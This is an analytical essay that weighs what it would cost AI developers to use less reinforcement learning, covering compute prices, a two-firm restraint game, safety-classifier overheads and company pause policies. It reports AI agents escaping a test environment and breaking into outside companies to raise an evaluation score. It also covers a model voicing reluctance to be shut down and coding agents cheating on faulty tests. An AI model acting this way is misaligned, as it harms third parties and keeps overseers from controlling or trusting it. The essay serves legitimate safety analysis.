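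A developer that suddenly needs more inference has to buy it at the short-term price. If that price were 50 per cent above average, the extra inference after halving RL would cost about $3.1 billion a quarter instead of $2 billion, and the price increase needed would be 11 per cent instead of 5. Running more RL on short notice would be just as expensive, but a company can postpone a training run more easily than it can make its customers wait.

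Long-term contracts reduce this problem for a developer that plans ahead. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about half due before 2031. The company is replacing short-term compute with cheaper dedicated capacity as that becomes available.

Such contracts could also make a low-RL design much cheaper for a while. Tully reports that 70 per cent of one $630 billion group of these deals, by value, cannot be cancelled. If demand was lower than Anthropic expected, it would have to pay for idle chips anyway, and using them to generate extra attempts would add little more than the cost of electricity. But the company could use those chips for RL instead, so limiting RL would stop costing it money only while it had more chips than it needed for both.

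The world's supply of AI compute, as well as money, limits very large increases in inference per query. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If half of OpenAI's compute served customers, using nine times as much inference for every query would have required between 50 and 75 per cent of the world's supply in total. If the five developers together used 40 per cent, with half of that serving customers, and all made the same change, they would have needed twice the world's supply.

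Smaller multiples would have been expensive but feasible. At Ord's rate, halving RL would have raised OpenAI's share from 10–15 per cent to about 12–18 per cent, and leading developers were already increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole.

The supply of inference compute is growing, but so are its uses. Stewart describes an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million agents at once, using leading models. If each agent needed nine times the inference, the same chips could run only about 3 million to 19 million. Epoch AI doesn't know whether there will be enough demand to use all that capacity. If there is, a low-RL developer would give up sales for every extra attempt it made, but otherwise extra attempts would become cheap.

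### Falling prices and the relative cost

According to Stewart, Epoch AI researchers David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance fell by about 47 per cent a quarter over three years. That is roughly a thirteenfold decline a year, faster than the five- to tenfold decline in Epoch AI's earlier reply to Ord.

Falling prices reduce the extra cost, in dollars, of a low-RL design. Suppose a task costs 10 cents with an RL-trained model and 90 cents with a low-RL system, a difference of 80 cents. If both costs fall thirteenfold in a year, the difference shrinks to about 6.2 cents. An insurer that checks a million claims a year would then pay about $62,000 extra instead of $800,000. It might well accept that for a system it had reason to trust more.

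The low-RL system still costs nine times as much, and that ratio matters to customers who buy more when prices fall. Anthropic's customers have bought much more as prices fell. Its net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900 per cent in September 2026. A company that spends its whole budget on AI agents would get only a ninth as much work from the low-RL system, however cheap each task became.

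The ratio could also grow, because a developer that uses little RL would miss the savings from training models to reason more concisely. Better sampling methods could reduce the ratio if they helped RL-trained models less.

At this faster rate of decline, a low-RL developer that got the full savings would reach its rivals' current price in about five and a half months if it had cut RL to a tenth and needed 3.2 times as much inference, or in about ten months if it needed nine times as much. A customer whose work an existing model already does well could wait that long and pay no more than today's price. A customer who wants each new model as soon as it comes out would have to keep paying the premium or use a system several months behind.

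## Whether developers would pay for a safer but costlier design

Under the last section's assumptions, halving RL would have cut Anthropic's adjusted profit by about $0.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company that thought RL was dangerous enough might accept the lower profit. But its rivals could keep their own RL and take its customers, so its decision also depends on what it expects them to do.

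### Two firms deciding how much RL to use

Suppose two equal firms, A and B, each choose between restraining RL and training heavily. The profits here are invented and in billions of dollars a year. If both train heavily, each makes 10 before counting accidents. If both restrain RL, their running costs rise and each makes 9. If only one restrains it, customers move to the cheaper product, so the restrained firm makes 5 and its rival makes 14.

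Each firm that trains heavily also creates a risk of a serious accident. The expected cost is 3 for that firm and 3 for its rival, because lawsuits, new regulation and public distrust would hurt both. The table gives profits after these costs.

| | B restrains | B trains heavily |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A earns 9, B earns 9 | A earns 2, B earns 11 |
| A trains heavily | A earns 11, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

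Both firms prefer 9 each to 4 each. But each earns 2 more by training heavily, whatever the other does, so both train heavily and earn 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies that want a slower pace but fear slowing down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of those companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

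In this example, restraint costs a firm 5 in lost business and saves it 3 in accident costs. It also saves the rival 3, which the firm has no financial reason to count. A firm will choose restraint on its own if the business it would lose is worth less than the accident costs it would avoid.

A lead over rivals can make restraint worthwhile for a developer. If A's product is so far ahead that A would lose only 2 in business by showing restraint, A gains 1 by doing so, whatever B does.

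Customers who are willing to pay for safety have the same effect. In mid-2026, many business customers were more worried about price. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40 per cent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 per cent. Sam Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

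Safety may do more to attract employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes what happened when recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice and were asked to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He says those companies then nearly always became more interested in the practice. The same approach could help a low-RL design if enough sought-after researchers cared about it, but the hiring advantage would have to offset a much larger cost than most workplace practices involve.

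Liability could raise the cost of not showing restraint. If courts made A pay more for accidents that its own models cause, so that its expected cost rose from 3 to 6, restraint would be the cheaper choice. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. That standard might not cover ordinary RL, because a court could decide that a method every developer uses is reasonable. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest accidents. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own.

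Under a common rule, the firms compare a payoff of 9 each with a payoff of 4 each. To deter cheating, the expected penalty must exceed the 2 that a firm gains by it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must be more than 4.

The firms might also limit RL without a formal rule, because they compete year after year. A firm that breaks an informal understanding gains 2 in the first year, then loses 5 in each later year if its rival responds by training heavily too. In this example, keeping to the understanding is more profitable as long as the firm values a dollar of next year's profit at 29 cents or more today. But each firm would have to know how much RL the other was doing, which AI companies rarely disclose. And if a year's head start could put one firm permanently ahead, the threat of retaliation would deter much less.

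All of this assumes that the firms believe heavy RL is dangerous. If they put the expected accident cost at 0.3 instead of 3, each gets 9.4 when both train heavily, which is more than the 9 each gets when both hold back, so neither would want a common rule. In this example, the firms prefer joint restraint only when they put the expected cost above 0.5. Seth Herd doubts that the argument against RL could persuade legislators, and if it also fails to persuade the firms, they would have little reason to make a voluntary agreement.

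### Safety costs that developers already pay

Some safety measures add to the cost of every query, as a low-RL design would. The best-documented ones are Anthropic's classifiers, models that check users' queries and the main model's answers, and block help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues designed them to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In an automated test reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a model with the classifiers refused over 95 per cent of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of inference and made the model refuse about 38 more of every 10,000 queries from real users.

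Sharma and colleagues called the extra computation and refusals compatible with practical deployment. But a year later, a team that included several of the same people wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that both had limited the system's viability. They set out to reduce them.

They first used a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, to catch attackers who disguise an answer so that it looks innocent on its own. This took about 50 per cent more compute than the original system, which would bring the overhead to roughly 36 per cent. They then added a smaller classifier to screen all traffic and pass only about a tenth of it to the larger one. Together with newer models and better software, this cut the overhead by a factor of 5.4, to about 7 per cent.

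The largest saving came from replacing the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final overhead at about 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4. The new system refuses about 5 harmless queries in 10,000. It is also harder to defeat. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, while Cunningham and colleagues report 13 in 695,000 for the original design.

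The next table compares these overheads with the extra inference that a low-RL developer would need at Ord's exchange rate.

| Measure | Extra inference |
|---|---|
| Classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues | About 1% |
| Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues | 23.7% |
| RL cut to half | 41% |
| RL cut to a tenth | 216% |
| RL cut to a hundredth | 900% |

An overhead of 23.7 per cent corresponds to cutting RL by about 35 per cent, or by only 19 per cent at the steeper rate, where ten times more RL is worth ten times more inference. The 1 per cent overhead that Anthropic eventually reached corresponds to almost no cut. Unlike a company that adds classifiers, a low-RL developer would save some money on RL, but after a deep cut that saving is small compared with the inference bill.

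If half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 went on serving customers, a 1 per cent overhead on all queries would have cost about $50 million, and a 23.7 per cent overhead about $1.2 billion. The larger cost would explain why Anthropic wanted a cheaper system.

Low-RL developers could try to reduce their own extra inference cost by similar means. They could run extra attempts only when the first answer looks doubtful, which resembles Anthropic's two-stage design. But the probe has no obvious equivalent. A classifier only has to recognise dangerous content, and the main model's activations already contain much of the information it needs. A low-RL system needs extra inference because the model has not yet found the answer.

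Anthropic could also measure the benefit of its spending on classifiers. The first ones reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent in its tests, and the company keeps checking the system by paying people to attack it. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, whatever its competitors do. No comparable figure exists for how much less likely a model is to scheme if its developer halves its RL, which would make that expense much harder to justify.

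### Paying for reasoning that people can monitor

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers considered a cost closer to that of a low-RL design. A smaller model that reasons for longer costs more to run than a larger model that reasons briefly, but its reasoning is easier to monitor. The researchers called this extra cost the "monitorability tax."

Suppose the smaller model has a quarter of the parameters, so each token costs about a quarter as much. If it needs six times as many tokens to do equally well, its answers cost 1.5 times as much, and the tax is 50 per cent. It also has fewer weights to read from memory, so it can write faster. If it writes four times as fast, the longer answer takes only 1.5 times as long.

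With these numbers, the monitorability tax is slightly higher than the extra inference needed after halving RL. In both designs, a developer gives up some ability in a single pass through the model and recovers it by using more tokens. But the smaller model can have as much RL as the larger one, so a developer could accept the monitorability tax without reducing RL. Anyone who mainly wants to read a model's reasoning may prefer this option, though it does less for someone who worries that RL gives models the wrong motives.

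The idea shows that a leading developer takes this kind of trade between cost and safety seriously enough to study it. The classifiers are stronger evidence because Anthropic runs them on real traffic.

### What companies say about slowing down alone

A developer that adopts a low-RL design when its rivals don't is restraining itself unilaterally, and Anthropic has described when it would do that. The first version of its safety policy, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

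Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy describes a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weaker safety measures, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns.

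Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument for its own systems. It would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good. The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still included an appendix of commitments about competitors.

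The two situations match two conditions in the two-firm model: a lead over rivals and restraint by every firm. The second commitment is more surprising, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would exploit its rivals' restraint. If Anthropic means it, it would rather match careful rivals than undercut them, and the main obstacle is finding out what those rivals are doing.

Neither situation seemed close in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. Under the policy, Anthropic also promises a significant effort, but not necessarily a delay, to match a single competitor's much better safety measure if it could do so at similar or lower cost. This clause would commit Anthropic to little if the measure were a low-RL design that cost more to run, unless the rival was paying just as much for it.

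Later statements follow the same pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). According to a summary by Fudan University, the company expected a pause by a single laboratory to achieve much less, since that laboratory would fall behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to that step alone. The other two would limit the rate of progress, first among democratic countries and then worldwide. Both need coordination, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

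Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus the same way. In his reading, Anthropic will accept the outside evaluators, but will accept anything more only if it applies to the whole industry. He says Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own AI research. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would pay for safety, which would be natural in a document written to sell shares.

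Anthropic's shareholders would have limited power to stop it from paying for a safer design. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance their financial interests against those of others affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. After the share sale, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. An independent trust can choose a majority of the board. This structure lets managers accept lower profits for safety, but Anthropic could still lose customers or run short of money for chips.

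Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. The most precise recent example is a small one. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models, according to an announcement quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop rather than slow down, considers this absurdly inadequate.

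Price trends allow a rough comparison between the 14-day wait and a limit on RL. If the cost of a given level of performance falls by 47 per cent a quarter, being 14 days late is like having costs about 10 per cent higher. For a developer that starts from the cheapest mix of RL and inference, halving RL raises their combined cost by 11 per cent, and cutting it to a tenth is like being about three and a half months late. A company willing to lose two weeks might therefore also be willing to halve its RL. However, the 14-day wait probably delays Anthropic's progress by less than two weeks, because its researchers can keep using older models in the meantime.

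Companies have also stopped work for longer than a scheduled wait. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios, Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay at Anthropic too. A pause after an accident is temporary, and a company can try to make up the lost time, but a low-RL design would keep costing money for as long as the company used it.

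### Extra reasoning can make behaviour worse

A developer paying for a low-RL design would want some assurance that the extra inference is harmless. Two studies from 2025 found that longer reasoning can have bad effects.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. One question says that you have an apple and an orange, adds a 61 per cent probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is two, but Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 got such questions wrong more often with longer reasoning, because they tried to use the irrelevant probability.

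The same researchers asked models about being turned off. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that expressed willingness fell from 60 to 47 per cent when it reasoned for longer. With little reasoning it tended to deny having any instinct for self-preservation, and with more it often described a reluctance to stop existing. Most of the models gave stable answers at every reasoning length. Statements about shutdown are also weak evidence about scheming, because they are not attempts to resist it. Still, the results show that a safety test run with short reasoning may not describe how a model behaves with much more inference.

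Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, measured how often four Qwen3 models comply with harmful requests. These models can answer either directly or after written reasoning, and GPT-4.1 rated their replies for harmfulness.

| Model | Harmful replies, reasoning off | Harmful replies, reasoning on | Maths accuracy, off | Maths accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 35.1% |
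| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% | 11.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 42.1% |

Reasoning made every model more likely to comply, and tripled the compliance rate of the 32-billion-parameter model. Yan and colleagues think the reasoning came to focus on how to carry out the request, for example by writing a detailed tutorial, and no longer addressed whether to comply.

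Fine-tuning eight models on worked solutions to grade-school maths problems had a similar effect, raising the rate of harmful replies by about 5 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning on the same questions with a task that only required copying text made almost no difference. The models learned by imitating written solutions, with no rewards involved, so a developer that distils its system's long reasoning back into the model could run into the same problem without doing any RL.

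Length alone did not seem to be the cause. The researchers rewrote a set of long solutions in two versions, one with lazy habits of thought, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and one without them. Harmful replies increased in all eight models after training on the lazy version, but fell in five after training on the other. So a developer may be able to avoid much of the harm by choosing its training examples carefully.

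Both studies examine long chains of reasoning, so they count most against a low-RL design that also relies on them. Taking a vote among many short attempts would avoid this particular problem. Neither study compares a low-RL system with an RL-trained one of equal ability, and complying with a request for illegal investment advice is a different failure from pretending to be aligned. The studies weaken the case for paying extra for a low-RL design mainly by showing that some of the risk a developer avoids by using less RL could return through the extra reasoning.

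### Whether a low-RL design could pay for itself

Some safety researchers think the idea of an alignment tax is too pessimistic, because a method that makes models safer can also make them more useful. They usually cite RLHF as an example of this negative alignment tax. Raters tend to prefer answers that are both helpful and harmless, so RLHF made models less toxic and much easier to use than base models. Every leading developer adopted it, and would have done so for commercial reasons alone.

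Critics reply that the base model is the wrong comparison, because a developer could instead ask its raters to judge only helpfulness. The resulting model would probably follow instructions at least as well and would refuse less, so the part of RLHF that makes a model safe still makes it less useful. Another objection is that RLHF may remove only the bad behaviour that raters can recognise, which would make a model look safer than it is.

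The first reply also applies to low-RL designs. They compete with RL-trained models of equal ability, so a low-RL design has a negative tax only if it is cheaper than those models or better in some other way that customers want. It might achieve this in three ways.

The simplest benefit is lower training costs. At Ord's rate, a developer that spends twice as much on RL as on inference over a model's lifetime would cut the combined bill by about 20 per cent if it halved its RL and made up the difference with more inference. For a company with few customers, some restraint on RL could cost nothing. But a rival in the same position would make the same cut to save money, so the low-RL developer would gain no advantage. The saving would also turn into a cost once the service became popular.

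Developers might also value more readable reasoning, since it could help engineers find faults faster and monitors miss less. For now, RL-trained models already provide much of this readability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high on difficult tests. The method measures how models reason by default and would not necessarily catch one that was trying to hide something. The paper also warns that changes in training could make reasoning less readable. If that happened, a low-RL design would become more attractive.

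Even then, the savings would probably be too small. In one case Anthropic has described, a separate model that reads everything another model writes adds around 25 per cent to the cost of inference. Even if readable reasoning made that monitor unnecessary, the saving would not cover the 41 per cent more inference that comes with halving RL.

Reducing reward-gaming failures could be worth much more. The Hugging Face break-in was an attempt to get a better score, the kind of behaviour critics of RL expect when models are rewarded for results. It interrupted training at one of the world's largest AI companies. Nobody has shown that less RL would have prevented it, but we can calculate how much prevention would have to be worth to justify the extra cost.

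On the earlier assumptions, halving RL would cost Anthropic about $0.8 billion a quarter after savings on training, or $3.2 billion a year. It would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of a $32 billion disaster from 20 to 10 per cent. Cutting RL to a tenth would cost about $34 billion a year, so it would have to prevent a disaster of that size every year to break even. A company would count only the losses it expects to bear itself, which may be a small part of the total harm.

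Using less RL also doesn't remove the opportunity to game a test. In the earlier example of a coding agent with some faulty tests, 1 per cent of attempts cheat, and cheating attempts pass three times as often as honest ones. A low-RL system that keeps trying until an attempt passes will deliver a cheating solution about 3 per cent of the time. That share stays constant because the model's weights don't change, whereas repeated training on the passing attempts would keep raising it. Developers can get part of the same benefit by repairing the faulty tests, which also makes an RL-trained model better at its job.
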